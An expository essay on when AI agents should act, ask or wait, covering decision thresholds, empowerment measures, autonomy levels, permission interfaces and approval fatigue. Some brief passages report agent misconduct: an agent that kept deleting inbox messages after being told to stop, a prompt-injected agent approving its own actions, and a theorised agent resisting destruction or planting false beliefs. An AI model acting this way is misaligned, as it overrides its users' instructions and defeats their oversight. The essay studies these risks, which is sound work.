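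The rule puts a value on each possible outcome, weights it by its probability and picks the option with the highest total. Some invented figures show how it works. If Ruth wants the place on the trip, booking it gains her 10. If she doesn't, booking it loses her 30, because she forfeits the deposit and has to write an awkward email. Waiting counts as 0 in both cases. If p is the probability that she wants to go, acting is worth

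10p − 30(1 − p) = 40p − 30.

This is positive when p is above 30/40, or 0.75. The agent needs to be much more than half sure, because a wrong booking does three times as much harm as a right one does good.

Now suppose that the agent can ask, and that the interruption costs Ruth 3. If she says yes, it books the place and she gains 10. If she says no, it does nothing. Asking is therefore worth

10p − 3.

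Asking beats waiting when 10p is more than 3, so when p is above 0.30. Acting beats asking when

40p − 30 > 10p − 3

30p > 27

p > 0.90.

The agent should wait if it is less than 30 per cent sure, ask if it is between 30 and 90 per cent sure, and act if it is more than 90 per cent sure. At 80 per cent, booking the place is worth 2 on average and asking is worth 5, so it should ask. If it had no way to reach her, it should book.

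The thresholds change with the circumstances. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when people are concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting, and that a failure to help does more harm when they are in a hurry, which lowers it. Asking also does more harm at some times than others. In this example, a question helps most when p is 0.75, where it improves the expected result by only 7.5. The agent should therefore never ask if Ruth is in a meeting and an interruption would make the result worse by 8.

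### Charging the agent for leaving her out

In the calculation so far, the only reason to ask Ruth anything is to prevent mistakes. As the agent gets better at predicting her, p moves towards 0 or 1 and the questions stop. An agent that copied her perfectly would never ask. The calculation leaves out any reason Ruth may have to want to decide for herself.

One way to include it is to charge the agent 2 whenever it acts without asking her. Acting is then worth

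40p − 30 − 2 = 40p − 32.

If the agent can't ask, it should now act only when p is above 32/40, or 0.80. If it can ask, it should act only when

40p − 32 > 10p − 3

30p > 29

p > 0.97, approximately.

For any charge c, the second threshold is (27 + c)/30. When c reaches 3, the amount deducted for asking a question, the threshold reaches 1 and the agent never acts unasked. Even if the agent is certain that Ruth wants to go, booking the place without asking her and asking first are both worth 10 − 3 = 7. With any larger charge, asking is better than acting unasked, however accurate the agent's predictions are.

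The example has no charge for waiting, because Ruth can still read the email and decide. But if the agent archived emails that it thought would not interest her, waiting would take a decision away from her too. If that also carried a charge of 2, the agent should ask whenever 10p − 3 is more than −2, which means p is above 0.10. It would then ask Ruth about trips that she had little more than a one-in-ten chance of wanting, and she might regret setting the charge.

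### Whether anyone can measure the charge

Researchers struggle to measure even the burden of an interruption, which should be easier. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, gave language models a modern version of Horvitz's rule. The model estimates how much the answer to a question would improve its decision, and asks only if the improvement outweighs the burden of the question. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 comparisons across guessing games, medical diagnosis, flights and shopping. But the researchers chose the value of this burden themselves and used the same value for every question. They describe modelling people's real mental effort as an open problem.

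The control-premium experiments offer a rough starting point for the charge. In the most careful one, the average participant gave up about 5 per cent to choose. On a gain of 10, that is a charge of 0.5, which would raise the threshold for acting only from 0.90 to about 0.92. Some participants paid to avoid deciding. For somebody who would give up 2 to do so, the charge is −2, and the agent should act once its confidence reaches 0.83.

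Watching what people let an agent do may not reveal the charge either. Suppose that Ruth and her father would each let the agent book things when it can't reach them, provided it is at least 80 per cent sure. Ruth's threshold is 0.80 because she puts a charge of 2 on being left out. Her father doesn't mind being left out, but a wrong booking would cost him 40 instead of 30:

10p − 40(1 − p) > 0

p > 0.80.

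Ruth and her father look identical until the agent becomes certain and asking a question lowers the value of the outcome by only 1. Ruth would then prefer the agent to ask, which is worth 9 to her, than to act, which is worth 8, while her father would prefer it to act, which is worth 10 to him.

People seem to differ a good deal. In interviews for *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026), a study of AI that offers help unprompted, the certainty participants said they required before accepting help ranged from 50 to 100 per cent. The same person can also want different things at different times. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could learn such preferences from four simulated users over four months. The researchers based the users on characters from two television comedies and gave each 14 preferences about matters such as when the agent should act alone.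 For 18 of the 56 preferences, a user wanted one thing at work and another in private life.

The agents learned these preferences poorly. Those that searched their records of past conversations did no better than those with no memory. Agents that kept notes in files did better, but they also applied what they had learned at work to private matters. Real users might give clearer signals than simulated ones, or stop correcting the agent long before the four months were over.

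Horvitz let LookOut's users enter their own values for the outcomes or directly set the two thresholds, for asking and for acting. Ruth could set thresholds without knowing any decision theory, with a high one for weekends and a low one for electricity bills. She would not have to explain whether she was worried about mistakes or wanted to make the choice herself.

There is some evidence that people like agents that adjust in this way. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025), participants trusted an agent more, and worried less about their privacy, when its autonomy depended on the risk than when it had no autonomy. A fully autonomous agent had no significant advantage over one with none.

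### Bad estimates, bad timing and shared attention

The rule also depends on accurate probabilities. Suppose the agent is right in only 80 per cent of the cases where it estimates a 95 per cent chance of being right. It acts in all of these cases and gains 2 on average, whereas asking would have gained 5.

*PRISM* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that unreliable estimates of a user's need can make an adaptive rule for offering help worse than a fixed one. Its system offers help only if the probability that the user will accept is above a threshold, which depends on how likely the user is to need help and on how bad an unwanted offer or a missed chance to help would be. When the estimates of need were unreliable, 32 per cent of the offers made with this threshold were unwanted, compared with 28 per cent with a threshold fixed at 50 per cent. With better training, the full system reduced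 the share to 23 per cent. For GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model without such a rule, it was 52 per cent.

The value of a question also depends on when the system asks it. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a threshold suited to a single decision may not suit a task with many steps, because handing a decision back helps most before the agent has committed itself. Ruth has a real choice of dates for the Lisbon trip before the agent buys the flights, but very little choice afterwards. People's attention matters as well. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites a 2004 experiment in which the timing of an interruption affected how well people did their task. Horvitz found that the longer an email was, the longer people wanted to look at it before LookOut offered to help, and the program could learn how long to wait for each user.

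The problem gets harder when several agents work for one person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that can search old records for a missing detail, ask the person, or work on parts of the task that don't depend on it. The model assigns separate penalties to interrupting the person, to the time an answer takes and to each delay. Each failed search makes the next less likely to succeed. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the detail is in the records, and each search has a 50 per cent chance of finding it if it is there, the first search has a 25 per cent chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 17 per cent chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 10 per cent chance.

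Wang and colleagues find that an agent with plenty of other work may do better to ask earlier, because the person can answer while it carries on. They also prove that no method that ranks questions by looking at each task separately is always best, because answering one question delays the others. Their own method considers tasks in pairs, and in simulations its costs were on average 18 to 31 per cent lower than those of three common rules for when to ask.

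In this model, a detail from the records is as good as an answer from the person. That is reasonable in one of the paper's examples, where a coding agent needs to know which time zone to use for a sales report. But if Ruth's agent looks up where she stayed last year and books the same hotel, it avoids interrupting her by making the choice for her.

### Empowerment

The other rule doesn't require the agent to know whether Ruth wants to go on the trip. It uses empowerment, a measure of how much a person's actions can affect the future state of their surroundings, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. Formally, empowerment in a situation s is the maximum mutual information between the person's actions A and the later state S′:

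E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s), where I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s).

H measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. The mutual information is how much knowing what the person did reduces the uncertainty about what happens next. The maximum is over all the ways the person might choose, so the measure depends on what she could do rather than what she usually does.

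Suppose that Ruth is in a hallway with four doors, each leading to a different room. If she picks each door with equal probability, the uncertainty about where she will end up is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Once we know which door she picked, no uncertainty is left. Her empowerment is

2 − 0 = 2 bits.

If somebody locks two of the doors, it falls to

log₂ 2 − 0 = 1 bit.

Now suppose all four doors are open, but a machine carries her to a random room whichever one she picks. She could still end up in any of the four rooms, but knowing her choice no longer helps predict which, so her empowerment is 2 − 2 = 0 bits. She also has no control by Seligman and Maier's definition.

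### Assistants trained to empower people

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) were the first to test the idea with real users, in *AvE*. If heavy boxes block a hallway, a robot could carry a person past them or move the boxes aside. The researchers wanted the robot to move them, because the person can then go wherever she likes without the robot having to guess where.

In one simulation, a person stood in the middle of a grid with a block on each side. One assistant tried to infer which of two destinations she was heading for. When her actual destination was neither of them, she reached it in only 55 per cent of trials, because the assistant sometimes moved a block onto it. A second assistant, which maximised her empowerment, got her there every time. But when her destination was one of the two, the first assistant also succeeded every time, and in about half as many steps as the second.

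Du and colleagues then had 20 people play a computer game in which they tried to land a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot shared the controls but couldn't see the flags. People landed successfully in 17 per cent of attempts with an ordinary copilot and in 33 per cent with one that was also rewarded for a rough measure of empowerment. The second copilot mostly kept the craft steady. When the researchers made this reward too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because a spacecraft in mid-air can still go almost anywhere and landing would remove those options.

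In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models that suggest code. They reasoned that people have little influence while typing something predictable, so the assistant should write the predictable part and stop where there is a real decision to make. They measured how likely each possible continuation of a program was, and trained the assistant to write the longest one whose probability stayed above a threshold. For example, if the threshold is 80 per cent and the next three pieces of code have probabilities of 98, 95 and 60 per cent, the assistant writes the first two (0.98 × 0.95 = 0.93) and stops before the third (0.93 × 0.60 = 0.56).

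Eighteen programmers tried this assistant and an untrained one whose suggestions had a fixed maximum length, and 78 per cent said they would enjoy using the trained one more. They accepted 8.1 per cent of its suggestions, compared with 6.2 per cent of the other's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. The trained assistant also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person instead of 333, and they were about half as long. The programmers may simply have liked having fewer and shorter interruptions. The study didn't include an equally brief assistant that stopped at arbitrary points, so it can't show that stopping at decisions made the difference.

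The method also places no value on making a predictable choice. Ellis and colleagues use a version of the measure based on what people actually do. Under that version, Ruth has no empowerment in the hallway if she always goes to the kitchen, even with every door open. An assistant that could predict her speech for her sister's wedding word for word would have no reason to stop before the end. Under the expected-value rule, by contrast, a large enough penalty for leaving her out would make an agent ask even when it was certain of her choice.

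### Options that nobody wants

Empowerment counts outcomes regardless of their value. Suppose Ruth's sister is holding a party behind one of the four doors. If an agent locked that door and opened two broom cupboards, Ruth could choose among five rooms instead of four, and her empowerment would rise from 2 to 2.3 bits, but she could not get to the party.

More options can also be a burden, as the research on choice overload suggests. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a measure that takes people's limitations into account, and they develop it further in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026). Their measure starts from goals. For each goal a person might have, the system estimates the probability C that she would achieve it if she tried, with a discount for delay. Her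 power, with the setting that the researchers favour, is

log₂ (the sum of C² over all possible goals).

If Ruth could be sure of getting into whichever of the four rooms she wanted, each C would be 1 and her power would be log₂ 4 = 2 bits, the same as before. The measures differ when she makes mistakes. Suppose that she is choosing a clinic. With 30 on the list, she finds the one that suits her only 30 per cent of the time, but with six she finds it 90 per cent of the time. Her power is

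30 clinics: log₂ (30 × 0.3²) = 1.4 bits;

6 clinics: log₂ (6 × 0.9²) = 2.3 bits.

An agent that maximised Ruth's power would therefore shorten the list. It would also sometimes ask her to confirm an instruction, because she might have given it by mistake and could not change her mind once the agent had carried it out. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a person presses the wrong button 10 per cent of the time and delay does her little harm, and the best policy is to ask for confirmation once. Asking more often would make her more likely to slip while confirming and have to start again. This approach can therefore also lead an agent to ask, even if nobody has assigned a penalty to leaving the person out.

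The measure is meant to cover a whole future, so an agent would have to weigh convenience today against a loss of power next year. That could matter to the council that gave up its last bus planner. But Heitzig and Potham give every possible goal the same weight, so a goal involving a broom cupboard counts as much as one involving a party. They suggest that a system could combine the measure with a gradually improving estimate of what people want, though this would bring back some of the guessing. Their results are proofs and hypotheses about simple imaginary situations, and the 2026 paper leaves tests to later work.

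### Other people's options

Empowering one person can disempower another. Suppose a clinic has four free appointments and Ruth's agent reserves three until she decides. This keeps Ruth's options open, but her neighbour, who could have had any of the four, can now get only one and may never learn why. The neighbour's empowerment has fallen from 2 bits to 0.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested how often this happens. They simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant on a small grid with boxes in the way, and trained the assistant to help only the user. They used 400 random layouts, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant. The bystander lost empowerment in this share of the layouts:

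| What the assistant could do | Trained to raise the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistant that inferred goals froze the bystander whenever the two people came near each other, probably because the bystander's movements got in the way of the user's goal. The one that maximised empowerment already treated the bystander's movements as random, so it had less reason to interfere. A more powerful assistant therefore did not always do more harm, and the objective made a large difference when the assistant was powerful.

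These percentages depend on the comparison the researchers chose, an assistant that moved at random and would sometimes free a trapped bystander by accident. A bystander who started in a blocked corner and stayed there could therefore count as disempowered, although the trained assistant had done nothing to her. Ruth's neighbour might reasonably complain about an agent that took the appointments, but not about one that failed to find her an appointment.

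Yang and colleagues also tried training the assistant to raise the sum of both people's empowerment. In 52 per cent of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one raised her empowerment, and in the rest it made no significant difference. But the user reached fewer goals. The researchers weighted the two people equally and acknowledge that there is no agreed way to choose the weights. Someone who pays for an agent might expect to be given more weight than a stranger.

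*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) proves a limit on how much an agent can both influence its surroundings and be open to influence from them over the same period. When two agents interact only with each other, one agent's influence equals the other's openness to influence. If Ruth and her software were two such agents, the software could not both influence her as much as possible and be as responsive to her as possible.

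Heitzig and Potham deal with conflicts between people by giving extra weight to those with the least power. Suppose four people can each choose between two options, so that each has 1 bit of power. With one setting of their formula, no increase in the power of three of them could justify taking away the fourth person's choice. This would protect Ruth's neighbour, but it might stop a city from closing a shop to build a hospital if that left the shopkeeper with no choices.

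An agent that followed the formula might also do things that few people would call empowering. Heitzig and Potham expect that it would usually let people pause it but would often stop them from destroying it, because destroying it would permanently deprive them of its help. It might give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them cooperate. Partly for these reasons, they propose that a system should only tend towards actions that score well, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one, since the measure will almost certainly miss something important about power.

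## Interfaces for delegating to AI agents

If Ruth can't understand an agent's question, she may not have effective control even when the agent asks it at the right moment. How much control she has depends a good deal on what the agent's designers let her see and change.

Suppose she wants the agent to get her and her father to Lisbon for her sister's wedding. It has to book flights and a hotel, and email her manager to ask for the Friday off. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe five ways of dividing such a job, each named after the user's role. (Other schemes, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), go by how well the agent performs or by the role it takes.)

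| Level | Ruth's role | How she gets to Lisbon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | She plans and books the trip, and the agent helps when she asks |
| 2 | Collaborator | They share the work, and she can take over any part of it |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and books, asking for her preferences, but she can't take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent contacts her only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential |
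| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and she can only watch or switch it off |

Feng and colleagues argue that developers choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability. For example, they can have a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a simple one run unattended. Feng and colleagues suggest that an independent body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. Such a certificate would cover what the agent can do without Ruth, but not how carefully she will supervise it. An approver who approves everything without reading it is in practice an observer, which Feng and colleagues list as an open problem. Ruth may also want different roles within one job, such as collaborator on the hotel and approver on the flights.

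### Starting the job

Ruth can ask the agent for help with the trip, or the agent can notice the wedding invitation in her email and offer to help. Adam, Diebel and colleagues (2024) call these user-invoked and technology-invoked task allocation in *Navigating autonomy and control in human-AI delegation*. If Ruth asks, she has already decided that she wants help and roughly what kind, whereas she has to read an offer and may not want it. An offer leaves the decision with her only if the agent treats no reply as a refusal.

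A company can also lead users to delegate by changing a default setting. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for many customers of Claude Code, its agent for programmers. In this mode an automated check reviews the agent's actions, so the user no longer has to approve them one by one. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users can switch back with a keyboard shortcut, and those who had set a different default kept it. Since people tend to stay with defaults, many customers will probably delegate these approvals without deciding to.

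### Agreeing a plan

A well-designed agent shows Ruth its plan before acting. It might propose to find flights that arrive on Thursday, book a hotel near the church and then write to her manager. Ruth adds that her father can't manage a change of planes, and decides to choose the hotel herself. In a couple of minutes, she has settled the agent's goal and who does each part.

Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) tested Cocoa, a system of this kind for scientists. The agent writes a plan in the scientist's project document and assigns each step to itself or to the scientist. The scientist can reassign steps, and can correct a step's result and rerun the step before going on to the next. Sixteen researchers used both Cocoa and a chatbot on questions from their own projects. They found Cocoa easier to steer, with a median rating of 4 out of 5 compared with 3, and nobody rated it lower than the chatbot.

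They also spent less of the session just reading what the agent had produced (33.6 per cent, compared with 54.1 per cent with the chatbot) and more of it working on the results. But they did not find Cocoa's output reliably more useful. Cocoa still gave them more control, which is a benefit if people value control for its own sake as well as for its results. There was no measurable loss in ease of use, though a study of sixteen people could easily have missed a modest one. The chatbot also had no editable plan, so the study can't show which of Cocoa's features made the difference.

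During the lab sessions, most participants gave nearly every step to the agent, some because they were curious about what it could do. Seven of them then used Cocoa for a week on real projects and kept more steps for themselves, including making strategic decisions, developing arguments and reading important papers closely. A short trial may therefore underestimate how much of their work people want to keep.

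Plans fail when nobody can foresee what the task will involve. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a Microsoft system that agrees on a plan with the user and then carries it out in a web browser. Its 12 test users liked editing plans, mostly to add their own preferences. But many changed their minds once the agent was working, and it did not always follow the new plan. Some also complained that it asked them to approve changes they had just requested. Long plans are also a problem because Ruth might accept thirty steps without reading them.

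### Setting limits

The plan covers one trip, but Ruth can also write rules that apply to everything the agent does. She might let it spend up to €600, require it to ask before sending an email, and forbid it to delete anything.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared such rules with two alternatives. In the experiment, 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent through a day of email and travel. Of the 18 actions the agent attempted, 11 were necessary for its tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, an automated reviewer allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action: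 spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Approved every action | Had an automated reviewer | Wrote rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Requests per person** | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| **Total time, including writing rules** | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| **Unrequested actions blocked** | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

The people who wrote rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left the decision until the action came up. When the agent asked, they approved 66.8 per cent of the unrequested actions, compared with 40.3 per cent in the group that reviewed everything. Perhaps people who have written a rule assume that any action they are asked about has already passed some check, but the experiment did not test this. Yan also recruited extra participants for the rules group alone, so the groups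 may have differed from the start.

Not every approval was a mistake, either. One of the unrequested actions was buying travel insurance for $12, and a user who saw the offer and wanted the insurance was exercising control by approving it.

In the experiment, "never" rules blocked every action they applied to, but the researcher had sorted the actions into categories beforehand. In a separate test, software did the sorting, and a "never" rule failed to block 14 per cent of the tools it should have. A rule is weaker still if it exists only as an instruction to the agent. Yan mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent started deleting messages from her inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

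### Letting the agent run

While the agent works, Ruth can watch it, pause it or give it new instructions. In Magentic-UI she could also take over the browser and hand it back. The agent would save her almost no time if she watched it throughout, and one test user said that doing so "defeats the whole purpose". But people who looked away sometimes struggled to work out what the agent had done.

Usage data suggest that people watch less closely as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. (A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message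 and the point where the agent stops.)

Anthropic thinks that experienced users have stopped approving each step and instead intervene when something goes wrong. This is plausible, though an agent that doesn't stop for approval also does more work that people could interrupt. Users who disliked the agent may also have quit long before their 750th session, which would make the remaining users look more trusting even if nobody had changed.

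In about a third of interruptions, people supplied missing technical information or a correction, and in 17 per cent the agent was slow or doing too much. In 7 per cent, people wanted to take the next step themselves. When the agent stopped on its own, it was offering the user a choice between approaches in 35 per cent of cases. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic warns that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

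Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. In a typical session, one instruction from an expert set off 12 actions, compared with 5 for a novice. The people who delegated most per instruction therefore knew most about the task, which is some reassurance that they were not simply giving up control. Ruth's remark about her father similarly determines which of hundreds of flights the agent can book.

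### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue occurs when people get so many requests that they stop considering them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that the user's review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, because the alternative was to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request gave users too little information. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

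Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of its permission requests. A perfect reviewer would approve 99 per cent if only one request in a hundred were bad, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid software testers. Partway through each session, testers were asked to approve an obviously dangerous command, and only 13.6 per cent refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after fifty or more requests. The check in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

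The testers were not protecting their own work, and Anthropic benefits when customers let its agent run for longer. But low stakes alone would not explain why the testers did worse as the requests increased. Asking for their approval also added almost nothing to the automated check. They caught 6 of the 116 commands it missed, so using both would have raised the share of commands blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

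People are much less passive when the agent asks them to approve a whole plan. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of its plans, but only 3 per cent of its requests to perform a single action. These figures are not strictly comparable, because someone who rejects a plan may want only a small change. Still, a plan is easier to understand than a command and gives people more to disagree with, so a few questions about plans may give them more effective control than hundreds about commands.

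### Choosing the checkpoints

Yan's participants took about eight seconds over each small approval, so forty in a morning would take Ruth just over five minutes. The bigger problem is that they would use up attention she may need for the one request that matters.

In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 48 people compared checkpoints at selected stages of a task with a single check at the end. The checkpoints reduced total time, and 81 per cent of participants preferred them. If Ruth learns at an early checkpoint that the agent has the wrong weekend, she can correct it before it looks for hotels. But people may not know where they need checkpoints. Some wanted only a final check for trivial tasks such as adding groceries to a basket, although agents often failed at the shopping task.

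Magentic-UI chooses checkpoints partly by whether an action is reversible. Its developers labelled each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The system asks before any action in the "always" category, performs those in the "never" category without asking, and lets a language model judge the rest. This could remove most requests. Anthropic estimated from nearly a million actions that only 0.8 per cent were irreversible, so an agent that asked only about those would stop eight times in every thousand actions. (The estimate came from Claude, which often could not see how a customer was using it.)

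For Ruth's trip, the agent would stop before buying non-refundable tickets and before emailing her manager. But it would book the hotel without asking, because she could cancel the booking, even though the hotel was the one thing she wanted to choose. An automated safety check would not stop it either, because booking a dull hotel is not dangerous. Checkpoints for irreversible actions protect Ruth from harm, but the agent also needs to know which choices she wants to make herself. She can tell it when they agree on the plan.

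The wording of the request matters too. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about permission requests for *Let the Agent Do It?*. They recommend that agents explain more clearly whether an action can be undone, and let people distinguish between refusing one action and refusing a whole approach. If Ruth rejects a flight through Madrid because she wants no connections, the agent might offer her one through Paris. Magentic-UI's users also wanted a third option besides yes and no.

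Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference. Ruth may have approved ten requests in a row because she was tired, and an agent that took this as permission to stop asking would keep acting without her approval even after she had rested.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reports that commercial agents often make people choose between frequent permission requests and an automated reviewer that they have little or no control over. Whichever they choose, the agent must not be able to give itself permission. Magentic-UI's developers tested 24 attacks on their agent, and none succeeded with its protections on. When they switched the protections off, a web page with hidden instructions could get the agent to log in to its own interface and approve its own actions.

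### Proving what the agent did

When the agent finishes, it tells Ruth that the flights and hotel are booked. To check this, she needs evidence from outside the agent, such as the airline's confirmation page. She also needs to see what the agent decided along the way. If it ruled out a hotel because it misread "no lift" as "no left luggage", a confirmation from the hotel it booked instead won't reveal the mistake.

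*HANSEL* (2026) tested an interface that collects the evidence behind a web agent's answer and lets people inspect or correct it there. With an ordinary interface, people often had to visit the websites themselves and repeat the agent's work. With HANSEL, they engaged more with the evidence, but some checked only that the agent had taken the expected steps, not whether it had done them correctly.

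Magentic-UI's users varied just as much. One reviewed all the screenshots and code, while another noticed that the agent had taken aquarium prices from an unofficial site and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." That may be reasonable for aquarium tickets, since the most she could lose is a few dollars, but Ruth should probably spend a minute checking that the name on her father's plane ticket matches his passport.

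### Undoing it

An undo button can save users from approving every action beforehand, if they notice mistakes in time. *Task-State Governance* (2026) compared a conventional conversational agent with TaskVM, a system designed to let users check an agent's work on a computer screen and recover from its mistakes. On average, the 37 participants rated their control over recovering from mistakes at 5.56 out of 7 with TaskVM and 4.63 with the conventional agent. They also rated their trust higher with TaskVM, at 5.54 compared with 4.36.

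These ratings measure how people felt, but some participants also used the extra control. Eleven reversed something with TaskVM, compared with two with the conventional agent. Most of the reversals came in tasks where they had not been told to undo anything.

Whether an action can be undone may depend on what happened before and after it. An agent that deletes a calendar entry can restore it only if it saved a copy. If the agent changes the family's shared wedding spreadsheet and Ruth's sister then adds twenty guests, restoring the old version could delete those guests. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) propose five classes of reversibility and apply them to 536 tools that agents use. Their ratings disagreed with existing labels for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare. An AI-assisted reviewer who checked some of their ratings agreed with only about half.

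Even so, the classes may help agents decide when to ask for approval. In 29 recorded runs in which an attack had succeeded, a system that used the classes would have stopped the relevant action every time, while a simpler rule that only distinguished reading from writing would have stopped it in 18. Using the classes required only nine more approvals than the simpler rule across 1,209 harmless runs.

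Nobody can reliably unsend an email, so Ruth needs a preview of the message to her manager. She should see the exact text and the recipient, because if the agent only asked for approval to "send the leave email," she would not know that it had asked for the whole week off. The students who regretted letting an agent email their professor had not seen a draft.

### What developers ask of their models

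Checkpoints and previews limit what an agent can do without Ruth, but the model inside it also has to judge what to leave to her. Developers have begun to publish guidance on how their models should do this. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave and lists empowering users and developers among its goals. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

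These values can conflict. Suppose Ruth tells the agent to sort out the whole trip and not bother her. To be faithful to her instruction, the agent would book a hotel without asking, but out of concern for her agency it might ask which one she wants. OpenAI treats faithfulness as the foundation and instructions as ordinarily the clearest sign of what people value, so the agent should presumably book one. That seems right, since being able to delegate a choice is part of her control. The case would be different if her instruction hadn't covered the hotel.

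OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as a formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI says it wants models to follow applicable instructions even when some people would disagree with the result, because it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom. But those instructions come from OpenAI and from developers who build products with its models, as well as from users. If an airline built Ruth's agent, the agent might follow the airline's instruction to show its own flights first.

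There does not yet seem to be a public test of whether models respect human agency. One could give an agent tasks it can finish alone, include some choices the user has said she cares about, and count how often the agent leaves those choices to her. The test would also have to count needless questions, or an agent could pass by asking about everything. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask for clarification when a task is ambiguous. Its usage data show that Claude does ask, but not whether it asks about the things people want to decide.

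### Whether to build agents that need people less

Developers also disagree about whether to aim for agents that work with people or agents that can work without them. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) think that too much AI research aims at complete automation. They accept that automation is sometimes good, but deny that AI has to develop in that direction.

Unger and Narayanan want more research on what they call white-box agents, which show their sources, assumptions and intermediate steps so that people can join in partway through. They ask readers to imagine that nobody had ever shared source code, and that AI had learned to produce only finished programs. Programmers could not have read or changed what it made, so it would have replaced them instead of making them better at their work. They think AI for law, medicine and much of science could turn out like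 this, because there are few public records of how people in those fields get from a question to an answer. They also want agents that respond quickly, because people can't have a conversation with an agent that takes twenty minutes to answer each question.

A simulation with Magentic-UI gives their view some support. Working alone, the agent completed 30.3 per cent of a set of difficult research tasks. When it could get help from a simulated user with extra information about each task, it completed 51.9 per cent, although it asked for help in only 10 per cent of the tasks. But the extra information included a human-written plan for solving the task, and the agent ran on GPT-4o, so a stronger agent might have needed no help.

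Someone who favours full automation can reply that human help will soon cost more than it adds. Suppose that the agent needs 60 minutes to arrange the trip and Ruth spends 10 minutes on her part. She accounts for

10 / (60 + 10) = 14 per cent of the total time.

If the agent becomes ten times faster, she accounts for

10 / (6 + 10) = 63 per cent.

Further improvements in the agent would then save very little unless she did less. In practice, the agent would also have to wait until she was free to answer. Her help would become less valuable as the agent made fewer mistakes that she could catch, and its value may already be low for some kinds of review, since the testers caught 6 of the 116 commands. Feng, McDonald and Zhang accept that people can make the results worse when the information is too complex for them to understand. Keeping somebody involved for her own satisfaction could be hard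 to justify when other people are waiting for a result, such as patients who need a new drug.

This is a strong argument against having people check work that machines do better. It is weaker where people supply the aims, because Ruth's father may never have told the agent that he can't manage a change of planes. An agent could learn this eventually, but then the only reason to involve Ruth would be that she wants to take part. Her 10 minutes count against involving her in the calculation, but she may enjoy choosing a hotel for her family. She is less likely to enjoy typing in passport numbers, which the agent can do alone.

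Unger and Narayanan's proposal also lets people choose whether to leave a white-box agent to work by itself or join in, which they can't easily do with an agent that shows only its final answer. But an agent that has to work in steps people can follow might be slower, or might miss methods that no person would think of. The records that would teach agents to show their work could also help companies replace the workers who made the records. Unger and Narayanan acknowledge that companies are already collecting such records for that purpose.
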